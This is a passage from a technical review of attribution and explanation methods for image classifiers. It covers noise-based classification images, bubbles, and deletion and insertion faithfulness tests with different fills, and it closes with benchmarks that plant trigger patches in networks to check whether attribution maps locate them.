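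Borji and Lin also tried ranking the patterns, either weighting them by the network's confidence or keeping only those above a confidence threshold, but the maps hardly changed. This is expected for a roughly linear model, because selecting patterns changes the amount of sampling noise in the map but not its expected shape. With a million patterns, the maps already had little sampling noise.

Some of the best evidence that the maps reflect the classifier comes from networks that Borji and Lin deliberately corrupted. They put a 3 by 3 pixel cross in the top left corner of half of the zeros in the training set and relabelled those images "1". The network then classified almost all clean digits correctly but classified every zero with the cross as a 1. Its classification images had a strong mark where the cross had been, along with the usual digit shapes. This test suits the method because the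 cross was always in the same place.

### Noise with some structure

Researchers often use noise that already resembles the subject so that they need fewer patterns. Borji and Lin built noise from wavy stripes of several sizes and orientations, combined in ways that occur in the training images. With a million patterns, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 35.5% on MNIST but fell from 23.7% to 21.7% on CIFAR-10. Patterns from a briefly trained image generator contain faint digits, and they gave readable maps after about 100 samples.

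Such a map provides less information about the classifier. If the patterns contain faint threes, any classifier that recognises threes will put those patterns in the same class, and their average will look like a 3 whichever part of the digit the classifier relies on.

On ImageNet, even structured noise gave poor results. Borji and Lin showed a million patterns to several networks and used the averages to classify 50,000 photographs. The best result, from ResNet-152, was about 90 correct answers (0.18%), compared with 50 (0.1%) for guessing. ResNet-152 never chose 564 of the 1,000 classes, and two other networks put all the patterns in a single class. The test was unfavourable to the method because the patterns were 32 by 32 pixels, while the networks were trained on images of 224 by 224. Borji and Lin expect better results with more samples and matching sizes.

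Adding noise to a suitable picture can also reduce the number of noise patterns needed. According to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, experiments with people that use only noise need thousands of trials per person, while a blurred base image reduces this to several hundred. *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* applied the idea to VGG-Face, a face recognition network retrained to classify gender. It needed a base image that a little noise could shift towards either gender. The researchers chose the 250th of 500 faces that changed gradually from an average woman to an average man. The network assigned this face a 54% probability of being female. A map made this way describes the network's behaviour near that face, which is often more useful than its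 behaviour on pure noise.

### Showing the picture through random holes

Gosselin and Schyns introduced a different kind of noise in 2001. Instead of adding noise to a picture, they covered the picture and showed small parts of it through soft-edged round holes, or bubbles, at random positions. (RISE does something similar with its random masks, but uses the model's score in place of right and wrong answers.) The bubbles image is

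B = (sum of the hole patterns on correct trials) / (sum of the hole patterns on all trials)

High values mark places that help the observer answer correctly. Murray and Gold object that this map contains less information than a classification image and that the holes can change how the observer does the task.

For an unbiased linear observer choosing between pictures X and Y, they prove that the expected bubbles image is

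u + v × (T × (X − Y), blurred twice by the shape of a bubble)

where T is the template, the multiplication is pixel by pixel, and u and v are constants. Suppose that X and Y differ only in their left half but the observer gives weight to both halves. A classification image shows both. In the bubbles image, X − Y is zero on the right, so the right half vanishes apart from some blur at the border. Someone searching a classifier for faults might miss exactly what matters, since a fault is often a response to something irrelevant. The double blurring also limits the detail. Murray and Gold suspect that it explains why bubbles seem to need fewer trials, in which case equally coarse additive noise might need no more.

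Their second objection is based on an experiment with Kanizsa squares. A Kanizsa square consists of four discs, each with a wedge missing. If the wedges face inwards, people see the outline of a square between the discs, although nothing is drawn there. Turning the discs slightly makes the square look fat or thin, and the task is to say which. In a control condition, all the wedges face down and to the right, so no square appears. Earlier experiments with additive noise had found that people used one or two whole sides of the illusory square, including the empty space between the discs. In the control condition they used a single disc.

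Murray and Gold repeated the task with bubbles, using three students and an average of 30 holes per trial. In the control condition, all three now used two or three discs. Murray and Gold argue that people use whichever piece is visible, so the bubbles image combines several strategies that nobody needs when the whole picture is in view. The illusory contours couldn't appear in the bubbles image, because a hole over an empty area reveals nothing.

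The experiment tested only three people and compared them with different people who had seen smaller rotations of the discs. Murray and Gold report that the earlier results held with rotations close to those in the new experiment, so the larger rotations are unlikely to explain the difference.

Gosselin and Schyns replied that the linear model was too narrow to set standards for research on how people categorise what they see. Murray and Gold (2004) answered them point by point in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*. They accepted that the model is incomplete but pointed out that many non-linear systems are close to linear over a small range of stimuli, and that nobody had offered another rigorous analysis of bubbles.

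Gosselin and Schyns also argued that an experimenter could recover the template by using holes one pixel wide and dividing the result by X − Y. This fails at pixels where X − Y is zero, and people use some of those pixels, including ones along the illusory contours. Where X − Y is close to zero, the division greatly magnifies the sampling noise.

Finally, Gosselin and Schyns presented experiments with faces in which bubbles did not seem to change people's strategies. Murray and Gold dispute the analysis, but their main answer is that finding no change of strategy in one task can't refute a change found in another. One of the face experiments also used 400 to 700 tiny holes, whereas earlier studies had used about 25 larger ones. Many tiny holes leave some of every region visible, which Murray and Gold agree would be an improvement. They suggest a similar method, multiplying each pixel's contrast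 by a random number close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so that the whole picture stays visible.

Part of this dispute carries over to neural networks. Suppose the score is max(a, 0.9 × b), where a and b each stand for a region and are 1 if that region is visible and 0 if not. When the whole picture is visible, hiding b doesn't change the score. But if each region is visible only a tenth of the time, revealing a raises the average score by 0.91 and revealing b raises it by 0.81, so b looks almost as important as a.

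Murray and Gold's defence of additive noise applies less well to classifiers. They argue that human vision is already noisy, so extra noise on the screen is unlikely to change how people do the task. Most trained image classifiers give the same output for the same input, and many were never trained on noisy pictures. Both kinds of noise therefore need checking against clean images when used on a classifier.

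### Classifiers of other kinds

Both kinds of noise work with any classifier, including those without gradients. A method published in 2021 uses them on a convolutional network for written digits, a support vector machine that separates speech from music, and a random forest that identifies sleep stages from recordings of the body's electrical activity. A support vector machine separates classes with the boundary that has the widest margin, and a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. The method adds noise to training examples or multiplies the examples by noise, and it can generate its own noisy samples if the training data are unavailable. Its developers found the resulting features easy to interpret in all three cases, and for convolutional networks the results matched those of leading explanation methods. Ease of interpretation is weak evidence, because the unreadable maps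 classified digits better than the readable ones.

The same team used the method in *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis*, which trained classifiers to tell from speech whether a person had been deprived of sleep. Each classifier labelled between 9,800 and 20,000 random probes, 100 for every frame of data. The researchers then subtracted the average of the probes labelled "before deprivation" from the average of those labelled "after deprivation". Positive values in the result mark voice features that the classifier associates with lack of sleep.

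To make the search more efficient, the team drew the probes from a reduced space found by principal component analysis, which describes the data by the few combinations of features that vary most. One could probe a photograph classifier the same way, but the map could then show only combinations of those main patterns, so it would probably leave out a small mark that occurs in few training images.

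### What the averages leave out

An average can miss a feature completely if the decision isn't linear. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when two pixels are both brighter than average or both darker. Among the "yes" patterns, each pixel is bright as often as it is dark, so its average is zero. The same is true of the "no" patterns, so the classification image is blank. The average *product* of the two pixels reveals the rule, because with unit Gaussian noise it is 0.64 for "yes" and −0.64 for "no". Finding such a pair means checking the products of all pairs, and a 784-pixel image has 306,936 of them.

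Like Shapley values, differences between class averages can't distinguish a classifier that needs either of two pixels to be bright from one that needs both. If the classifier outputs "yes" when at least one pixel is brighter than average, the class averages differ by 1.06 at each pixel. They also differ by 1.06 if both pixels must be brighter than average. Only the share of "yes" outputs distinguishes the two rules, since it is three quarters under the first and one quarter under the second.

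*Classification images*, a review of the field, describes ways to study such non-linear effects, including principal component analysis and formulas with terms for pairs of pixels. A less demanding option is to map how much each pixel varies as well as its average. *Noise, multisensory integration, and previous response in perceptual disambiguation* used this approach with people watching an ambiguous moving display, making one map for brightness and another for contrast. A contrast map would reveal whether a classifier responds to any strong deviation from grey, bright or dark, a response that would not show up in the averages.

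A noise map also reveals little about features that can appear anywhere in the image. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" if at least one of 784 pixels reaches a high brightness threshold, set so that half of the noise patterns produce a "yes". All pixels play the same role, so the expected map is flat, like that of a classifier that sums the brightness of the whole image. The difference between the class averages is 0.006 per pixel, compared with 0.057 for the summing classifier, so detecting it takes about 90 times as many patterns. This situation is common because convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole image. Borji and Lin suspect that their maps looked better for digits than for CIFAR-10 because digits are centred and aligned.

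One remedy is to discard information about position. *Evidence for adjustable bandwidth orientation channels* averaged the power spectrum of the noise, which measures the strength of stripes of each width and orientation wherever they occur. This method could show that a classifier responds to fine vertical stripes, for example, but not where in the image the stripes have to be. Another remedy is to keep a real object in a fixed place, cover it with noise, and study only the noise from images the classifier gets wrong.

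A map made from noise may not describe how the classifier behaves on real images, so this has to be tested separately. Borji and Lin mixed their MNIST maps with other images and counted how often the network chose the digit on the map, which would happen 10% of the time if the map had no effect. In equal mixtures, the network chose that digit 20.7% of the time when the other image was fresh noise and 10.2% of the time when it was a real digit. With real digits, the rate reached 21.4% only when the map made up 80% of the mixture. The average training image of a digit had much more influence than the map. When it was mixed equally with real digits, the network chose its digit 28% of the time. Averaged noise is faint, which may explain part of the gap, but the maps clearly influenced the network's response to noise far more than its response to digits.

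Adding weak noise to a photograph keeps the test closer to real images. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and n_i is the noise at pixel i before it is scaled by σ, then

average of (score × n_i) = σ × average of the score's derivative with respect to pixel i

where both averages are over the noisy copies. The result is a gradient map, smoothed over the neighbourhood of the photograph, that requires no access to the network's internals. The drawback is the cost. Even if the score is nearly linear around the photograph and the evidence is spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a colour image, a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 takes about 1.35 million runs for that one photograph.

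## Measuring faithfulness by deleting and inserting pixels

Two maps of the same image often disagree, and you can't tell by looking at them which is closer to what the classifier computes. The most common test removes pixels in the order a map ranks them, starting with the highest, and tracks the classifier's score. If the map is right about which pixels matter, the score should fall quickly. The test works on any classifier, but like occlusion, it needs something to replace the removed pixels, and the choice of replacement can determine which map does better.

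### Two curves and their areas

A deletion curve starts with the complete image. At each step, the experimenter replaces the next group of pixels with the fill, beginning with the highest-ranked group, and records the score. An insertion curve starts with an image made entirely of fill and restores the original pixels in the same order. The usual summary is the area under each curve, which is the average score over the steps. With n steps,

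deletion area = (1/n) × Σ_i score(image with the top i groups replaced)

insertion area = (1/n) × Σ_i score(image with all except the top i groups replaced)

where i runs from 1 to n. A good map has a low deletion area and a high insertion area.

Many studies use different fills for the two curves. Møller and colleagues, for example, follow the RISE paper's convention of zeros for deletion and blur for insertion. If both curves use the same fill, the insertion curve is the deletion curve of the reversed ranking, read from right to left. Comparing the two areas then means comparing deletion of the most relevant pixels first with deletion of the least relevant first.

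The map affects either curve only through its ranking of the pixels. A map that gives its top two regions the values 10 and 9 gets the same areas under the curves as one with the same ranking that gives them 10 and 0.1, so the test doesn't measure whether the sizes of the attributions are right.

Each curve also reveals ranking errors that the other doesn't. Suppose an image has three regions, and let a, b and c each be 1 if the corresponding region is visible and 0 if not. If the score is max(a, b), c is irrelevant. The rankings (a, b, c) and (a, c, b) have the same insertion curve, (0, 1, 1, 1), although the second puts the irrelevant region ahead of a relevant one. Their deletion curves are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0). If the score is a × b instead, both rankings have the deletion curve (1, 0, 0, 0), and only their insertion curves differ.

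### How the fill can decide the winner

Suppose a model computes f = 3x₁ + x₂, and the input to explain is x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 1, so the score is 1.6. One map ranks x₁ first and another ranks x₂ first. The table shows the score before deletion and after each deletion step.

| Fill | Deleting x₁ first | Deleting x₂ first | Lower area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6, 1, 0 | 1.6, 0.6, 0 | x₂ first |
| −1 | 1.6, −2, −4 | 1.6, −0.4, −4 | x₁ first |

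The formula w(x − b), introduced earlier for a single pixel, gives drops of 0.6 for x₁ and 1 for x₂ with a fill of 0, and drops of 3.6 and 2 with a fill of −1. The better ranking changes at b = −0.2. Both results are correct for the same model and input. The input x₁ has the larger weight, but it is already close to 0, so setting it to 0 does little. A change of ranking between fills is therefore not always a fault in the test. Sometimes the two fills measure the effects of different changes to the input.

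The example also shows why judging an occlusion method by occlusion is circular. For a linear model, an occlusion map made by replacing one input at a time records w(x − b) for each input, which is exactly the amount that deletion with the same fill subtracts from the output. Such a map therefore always has the lowest possible deletion area for that fill, whether the fill is 0 and it ranks x₂ first, or the fill is −1 and it ranks x₁ first. The gradient is 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so it ranks x₁ first and has the lowest area only with a fill of −1.

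The advantage is smaller in a deep network. Occlusion measures the effect of removing one region from an otherwise complete image, which corresponds only to the first step of a deletion curve. Later steps depend on how the regions interact.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured the advantage for Shapley values. They made maps with four fills and tested each map with all four. Matching fills gave the best result in nearly every case, and a mismatch lowered the score by up to 0.07 on a combined measure on which a random order scores 0. The Shapley map scored 0.47 with the test's own fill and 0.40 with the worst mismatched fill, while the best method that doesn't hide anything scored 0.35. Matching fills therefore explain only part of the Shapley map's lead. But even the mismatched map was made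 by hiding whole superpixels, as the test did, so it had more in common with the test than a gradient map has.

### Rankings on real networks

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested how much the fill matters. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and drew deletion curves for over 2,000 photographs. Their fills included random noise, single values such as zero or the mean, local averages, shuffled pixels, and versions of the image with some frequencies removed. The ranking of the methods by deletion area changed greatly from one fill to another, and choosing the right fill could often put a particular method first.

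The insertion rankings looked much more stable across 11 fills and 14,000 explanations. Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. They measured the distance from each partly filled image to the closest training image in the network's internal features. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far out of distribution by this measure, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data.

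Their explanation is that insertion begins with an image unlike anything in the training set. The best-scoring map is the one whose first few pixels make this image recognisable to the network, and much the same maps do this well whichever fill is used. A stable ranking could then reflect how the network handles strange images rather than the original. With a vision transformer, the deletion ranking was as unstable as before, and the insertion ranking was slightly unstable too.

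The 80% figure is weaker evidence against insertion than it seems, because it shows where the area lies but not where the methods differ. If the out-of-distribution steps add 0.5 to every method's area, they don't affect the ranking. Testing whether those steps decide the ranking would require checking where the methods' curves differ.

### Checking the linear proofs

Picard and colleagues also prove two results for linear models. When deleted inputs are set to zero, removing them in descending order of weight times value gives the lowest deletion area. Occlusion, RISE, Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input all produce this order, so all four are optimal. This agrees with the first row of the table.

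In the second result, the fill adds random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, to an input instead of replacing it. Picard and colleagues conclude that the best order is descending order of weight, as given by the plain gradient and by SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The order should be reversed, because the noise averages 0.5 and adding it to an input with weight w changes the score by 0.5w on average. To keep the area low, the inputs with the largest weights have to change last.

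In the two-input model, adding noise to x₁ first gives average scores of 1.6, 3.1 and 3.6, while adding it to x₂ first gives 1.6, 2.1 and 3.6. The gradient's order is therefore the worse of the two. If the noise averaged zero, the expected score would stay the same in either order, and every method would tie. The broader claim that the fill determines which method is optimal holds despite the error, because fills of 0 and −1 are enough to establish it.

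### A fill that means nothing to the network

A good fill for these tests should remove information about the original image and keep the altered image close to the training data. Picard and colleagues measured removal by how far the logits fell as the fill covered more of the image. They found that the existing fills that removed more information also pushed the images further out of distribution. Most of the fills also weren't neutral, since the network often still predicted some class with confidence when the whole image consisted of fill.

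Generated content doesn't solve the problem. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, the deletion test will replace the snow first, and an inpainting model will fill the gap with more snow. When the test reaches the dog, the inpainting model may replace that with snow too, which adds evidence for the class. Picard and colleagues conclude that the fill should depend on the network and not on the image.

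They generate such a fill by searching for an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. The search minimises

‖ h( F⁻¹( r × e^(iφ) ) ) ‖²

where h gives the activity of that layer, r is the average strength of each spatial frequency in the dataset, φ is the list of phases (which determine where the light and dark parts of each wave fall), and F⁻¹ turns frequencies back into pixels. Only the phases change, so the image keeps the frequency content of an average photograph. If the search succeeds, the logits come only from the constants in the last layer. The resulting images look very different for different networks.

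In their measurements, this fill gave a better trade-off between removal and distance than the others. But the search requires access to the network's internals and may not reach zero activity. It also targets zero activity only for an image made entirely of fill. During most of a deletion curve, the image is part photograph and part fill, and the objective doesn't ensure that the boundaries between them have no effect. A better trade-off also doesn't show that the fill identifies the more faithful map.

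### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed an earlier remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in 2018. It replaces the top-ranked pixels with a fixed value throughout the dataset, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new classifier was trained on images containing that value, a fall in accuracy is more likely to reflect lost information than missingness bias.

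Testing five methods at five levels of removal takes 25 newly trained networks, and more if the experimenter repeats each training run. Another problem is that the new networks are not the one the maps explain. Suppose the original classifier recognises a dog only by its face. A faithful map ranks the face first, so ROAR removes it, and the new classifier learns to recognise the body. Accuracy stays high, so the faithful map scores poorly. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) add in *AIM* that the pattern of missing pixels can itself reveal the class, and a classifier trained on such patterns can learn to use them.

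ROAD, an alternative that takes less computation, leaves the classifier unchanged and fills in each removed pixel by interpolating between its neighbours and adding a little noise. But the neighbours may contain enough information to restore what was supposed to be removed.

### Combining the two curves

Blücher and colleagues keep the classifier and the fill but change how the results are summarized. They built 40 versions of the test from five fills, four numbers of superpixels (from 25 to 5,000) and two differently trained ResNet-50s, and ran them on 100 ImageNet photographs. The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings of the same few methods when the most relevant superpixels were removed first, and 23 when the least relevant were removed first.

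Much of this disagreement tracked the result for a random order. Let r be the average area under the curve when superpixels are deleted at random. Deletion area can't fall below 0 and insertion area can't exceed 1, so even a perfect map can beat the random order by at most r on deletion and 1 − r on insertion. With a harsh fill, r might be 0.1, which leaves a good map almost no room to do better than random on deletion. With a mild fill, r is close to 1 and the same is true of insertion. With the harshest fills, the random order beat established attribution methods on both curves.

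The remedy is to subtract one area from the other:

symmetric relevance gain = insertion area − deletion area

Both areas use the same fill. A random order scores 0 on average, and the theoretical maximum is 1 for any r. With this measure, the 40 tests produced only 7 rankings, which differed mainly in the order of neighbouring and low-ranked methods. For one method, the variance of the score over the 40 tests was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 for deletion and 0.0128 for insertion. The measure takes little extra computation, since it only requires both curves.

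When Picard and colleagues calculated the combined measure for 12 methods and 10 fills, it was as unstable as the separate areas. In their view, Blücher and colleagues found it stable because they had left out fills that remove a lot of information. That may be part of the reason, but one of Blücher and colleagues' five fills, patches from other training photographs, quickly destroyed the network's confidence in the original class. The number of methods also matters, because a longer ranking has more neighbours that can swap places. The combined measure corrects for how harsh a fill is, but it can't correct for a fill that resembles a class or for a map made with the same fill as the test.

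### Adversarial pixels

In adversarial information masking, Hsieh and colleagues take replacement pixels from an adversarial copy of the image, which has small changes chosen to make the classifier fail. To make the copy, they add slight noise to the image and then change it in ten steps. Each step moves every pixel in the direction that increases the classification error, but keeps it within a set limit of its original value. The limit is just large enough that the complete copy reduces accuracy to about chance. The test then replaces the image's pixels with the copy's, in the order the map ranks them.

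The altered images look almost like the originals, with no grey patches. However, the test needs ten backward passes per image and access to gradients, so it no longer works on a black box. It also measures something different from occlusion. A person can still see a dog's face after the swap, and the score falls because of a pattern designed to mislead this network. A map that does well on this test marks pixels where the network is easy to disturb, which may not be the pixels whose content it normally uses.

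The image results cover three datasets and three convolutional networks. In the table, "lost" is the share of the possible accuracy loss that occurs when the most relevant pixels are removed first, and "kept" is the share of accuracy that remains when the least relevant pixels are removed first. Both are averaged over steps up to half of the image, and higher is better for both.

| Replacement | Measure | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Random order |
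|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Lost | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Zeros | Kept | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Interpolation | Lost | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Interpolation | Kept | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Adversarial pixels | Lost | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Adversarial pixels | Kept | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

When deleted pixels were replaced with zeros, Grad-CAM did no better than a random order if the most relevant pixels went first, but far better than both alternatives if the least relevant went first. This is probably because Grad-CAM marks smooth regions, so deletion removes a compact block, while a random order scatters black dots that disrupt edges across the whole picture. Integrated Gradients produces speckled maps, so it benefits from the same effect. With the other two replacements, Grad-CAM did best on both measures.

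Hsieh and colleagues also ranked the methods separately under each removal order and correlated the two rankings. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.76 with interpolation, 0.49 with adversarial pixels and −0.62 with zeros, so with zeros, methods that ranked high under one order tended to rank low under the other. Adversarial pixels gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 settings across images, sound and brain recordings, but interpolation was more consistent for all three networks on ImageNet.

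Another of their checks is a poor test of whether a replacement is unbiased. For a random order, they subtract the accuracy after removing the top-ranked pixels from the accuracy after removing the bottom-ranked ones, and treat a value near zero as a sign of an unbiased replacement. But the top and bottom of a random order are both random selections, so the expected difference is zero for any replacement. On images, replacing pixels with zeros passed this check with a difference of −0.001. Comparing each method with the random order on one curve at a time does expose the problem.

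### Where plain occlusion stands in 2026

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a workshop paper from the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision, compares 11 methods, including plain occlusion. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested them on ResNet-50, ViT-Base (a vision transformer) and CLIP (a model trained to match pictures with captions), using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical datasets. They calculated all measures only on images that the model classified correctly. For occlusion, they used a 10-pixel window with a stride of 10. The table shows the ImageNet results, with occlusion's rank among the 11 methods in brackets.

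| Model | Occlusion, insertion (higher is better) | Best insertion | Occlusion, deletion (lower is better) | Best deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.248 (9th) | 0.630 | 0.073 (7th) | 0.038 |
| ViT-Base | 0.354 (7th) | 0.525 | 0.192 (11th) | 0.068 |
| CLIP | 0.289 (7th) | 0.397 | 0.145 (10th) | 0.062 |

These results are poor, but they apply to only one setting of the method. A 10-pixel window hides only 0.2% of a 224-pixel image, and windows that small can leave a map almost blank, so tiny differences could determine much of the ranking. The benchmark didn't try larger or overlapping windows. Kowsar and colleagues also don't name the fill for either curve, so readers can't tell whether it matched the fill in the occlusion maps.

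The two curves disagree here as well. Grad-CAM had the best insertion area for ResNet-50 and the worst deletion area.

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* ranks occlusion first overall for CLIP and third for ResNet-50. The overall ranking averages six measures: the areas under the deletion and insertion curves, PIC, AIC, infidelity and sensitivity. PIC and AIC both restore the top-ranked regions of a blurred image. PIC should measure the model's confidence relative to its confidence on the original image, and AIC should measure whether the model gives the right label. But in the paper's supplement, the PIC and AIC columns are identical in every row, including the spread, so the average appears to count one measurement twice. On ImageNet, occlusion comes second or third on that measurement.

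Sensitivity, the largest change in a map when the image changes slightly, raises another doubt. Occlusion gets a perfect 0.000 on ResNet-50, which Kowsar and colleagues attribute to the sliding window's lack of randomness. But a method without randomness can still give different maps for different images, and the same sliding window gets 0.467 on ViT-Base, so the zero needs another explanation. The average ranks also differ between the paper and its supplement (4.00 and 5.33 for occlusion on ResNet-50), as do the transformer's patch sizes (32 pixels in one and 16 in the other). The separate areas are safer to use than the overall ranking.

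Even the areas can be meaningless if the fill resembles a class. On a set of breast ultrasound images, occlusion on ResNet-50 had an insertion area of 0.864 and a deletion area of 0.913. Five of the other ten methods also had a higher deletion area than insertion area. With only two classes, the model has to assign the fill to one of them, and here it was probably the class that most of the images belong to. The score then stays high whatever the experimenter removes.

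Plain occlusion did much better when Formby, Wang and Smith tested it in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026). They trained a mask generator together with a ResNet-18 classifier, which saw both complete and masked images. They compared the learned masks with occlusion maps of the same classifier on 500 ImageNet photographs, using noise with each image's own mean and standard deviation as the fill. Occlusion had an insertion area of 57.20% and a deletion area of 18.66%, compared with 57.46% and 16.01% for the learned masks.

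Formby and colleagues report no spread for these averages. In the workshop benchmark, the insertion area for occlusion on ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across images. If the spread was similar here, the standard error with 500 images would be about 0.8 points, and the insertion gap of 0.26 points would be too small to distinguish from noise. The gap in deletion is more convincing. Occlusion's curves were also steeper over roughly the first 20% of the pixels, so it was better at picking out the few most important pixels, which the areas don't show.

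The insertion areas of 57% in one study and 25% in the other aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different classifiers and grouped pixels differently, and they may have used different fills. Blücher and colleagues' results fall between the two. With 25 superpixels and an inpainting fill that matched the one used in the test, hiding one region at a time scored 0.33 on the combined measure. That beat the gradient (0.30 with smoothing) and Integrated Gradients (0.24 at best). It was slightly below layer-wise relevance propagation (0.35), which passes the score backwards through the network layer by layer, and well below Shapley values (0.47). Plain occlusion seems to do about as well as gradient methods when its regions are large and the fills match. It does worse than methods that try many combinations of regions, as one would expect when the evidence is spread out.

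### When a method trains on the test

A measure becomes harder to interpret once a method optimises it. Ra-NEM, the network that learns to rank pixels, trains on the insertion curve with zeros, blur and noise as fills. Møller and colleagues then test it with zeros for deletion and blur for insertion, so both fills were also used in training. Its insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients.

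The photographs in the test were new to Ra-NEM, so the result shows that it learned a general skill of finding pixels that keep the score high when one of these fills covers the rest. Møller and colleagues argue that optimising the areas directly is principled if one accepts them as a definition of faithfulness. The argument is sound, but it depends entirely on that definition. A ranking could also do well because the pixels it keeps form an outline on a black background that the network recognises, even if the network relies on something else in the full picture.

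A test with several fills gives some information about this. For ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the combined areas were as follows.

| Fill | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The three methods rank in the same order with every fill, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur. Ra-NEM was trained with all three fills, so a fill not used in training, such as inpainted content, would be a fairer test.

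Møller and colleagues add checks that don't use the areas under the curves, but these provide less independent support than they seem to. One is another deletion test that replaces pixels with zeros. On ResNet-50, the predicted label changed after an average of 16.8% of the image was replaced in Ra-NEM's order, compared with 24.2% for RISE. Ra-NEM's maps also changed less than those of the other eight methods when the image changed slightly, but stable maps can still be wrong.

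In a third check, they randomised the classifier's weights, and the new maps had a correlation of only 0.05 with the old ones. This shows that the maps depend on the classifier, but it is weak evidence that they are faithful. Ra-NEM takes the classifier's internal activity as its input, so randomising the weights would change even an unfaithful map. Testing classifiers known in advance to rely on a particular feature, such as a planted trigger, would give stronger evidence.

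### A protocol for comparing maps

1. Use the same images, score and groups of pixels for every method. About 50 steps per curve are usually enough. If you want to explain mistakes, include images that the model gets wrong.
2. Choose at least three fills of different kinds, including one that none of the methods used to make its maps or to train. Run the classifier on images made entirely of each fill. If a fill gets a high probability for a class, don't use it to test maps of that class.
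3. Add a random order as a control, once with single pixels and once with blocks about as large as the details in the maps. A map made for a different photograph is another useful control, because it has the right texture and often a bias towards the centre but contains no information about the image in question.
4. Draw both curves with each fill. Report the two areas separately as well as their difference, next to the values for the controls. A method that beats the random order on only one curve may be benefiting from the shape of its maps.
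5. Compare the methods image by image. Report the average difference with its standard error, and the share of images on which each method wins. With a standard deviation of 0.17, the standard error of an average area is 0.017 for 100 images and 0.0024 for 5,000. Even a difference that is certain on average may go the other way for many individual images.
6. Name a winner only if it leads with every fill and on both curves. If the order changes, report which fill favours which method. If a method trained on one of the fills, give more weight to the others.

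Testing one map with 50 steps, two curves and three fills takes about 300 runs of the classifier, roughly half as many as making a typical sliding-window map.

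## Testing the methods on models with known faults

A more direct test than deletion and insertion curves is to map a classifier trained to make a particular mistake. Borji and Lin, for example, trained a network to classify a zero with a cross in the corner as a 1. If you paste a smiley emoji onto a few training photographs and relabel them "bullfrog", the network learns to answer "bullfrog" whenever the emoji appears. A map of the "bullfrog" score for a new photograph with the emoji should then mark the emoji. You can compare the map with the emoji's position without deleting any pixels.

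Researchers call this kind of planted fault a trojan or backdoor, and they call the pattern that activates it a trigger. Planting such a fault also guards against trusting a map because it looks right, a mistake *AttributionLab* calls confirmation bias.

### Sixteen methods and an edge detector

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted four such patches in networks trained on ImageNet. A smiley emoji made the networks label any photograph a bullfrog, and a clownfish made them label any photograph an albatross. A green star made them label wallets as orangutans, and a strawberry made them label red wolves as geese. Each patch was 64 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image and appeared at a random place. They blurred its edges so that the networks couldn't learn to detect just a sharp border. On new images, the patches worked 92%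 to 98% of the time.

Casper and colleagues then ran 16 attribution methods from the Captum library on 100 photographs with triggers, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG19. For each photograph, they calculated the correlation between the attribution map and a true map, which was 1 at every pixel of the patch and 0 elsewhere. The control was an edge detector, which ignores the classifier. Only occlusion consistently beat it, though five other methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, did slightly better on average.

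An earlier analysis of the benchmark measured the average absolute difference between the two maps and added a blank map as a second control. Most methods had a lower error than the edge detector, but all except occlusion nearly always had a higher error than the blank map. This is less serious than it sounds, because the patch covers only 8.2% of the image and a blank map therefore has an error of only 0.082. A map that marks the patch perfectly but has an average value of 0.1 everywhere else has a higher error, 0.092. Occlusion still did best on both measures.

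### Does the network use the whole patch and nothing else?

The comparison with the true map assumes that the network relies on every part of the patch and on nothing outside it. But two of the four triggers were designed so that the network also relies on what is outside the patch. For example, Casper and colleagues also put the green star on other objects without changing their labels, so the network had to learn that a star means "orangutan" only on a wallet. A faithful map should therefore mark the wallet too, but marking it counts as an error in this comparison.

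The network may also use only part of a patch, such as the emoji's eyes. If it uses a quarter of the patch's pixels, a perfectly faithful map that gives those pixels a value of 1 and all others 0 has a correlation of only 0.48 with the true map. If the network instead uses every pixel of the patch equally and the score is a simple sum, an occlusion map made with a 32-pixel window, moved one pixel at a time, has a correlation of about 0.90, even though it spreads well beyond the patch. The correlation therefore tends to be higher for solid blobs than for speckled maps, even when all the speckles are in the right place.

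A square occlusion window is particularly well suited to finding a compact square patch. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to have trouble with small features, large features and sets of features. This test covers none of these. They add that networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so finding one may be much easier than finding a real fault.

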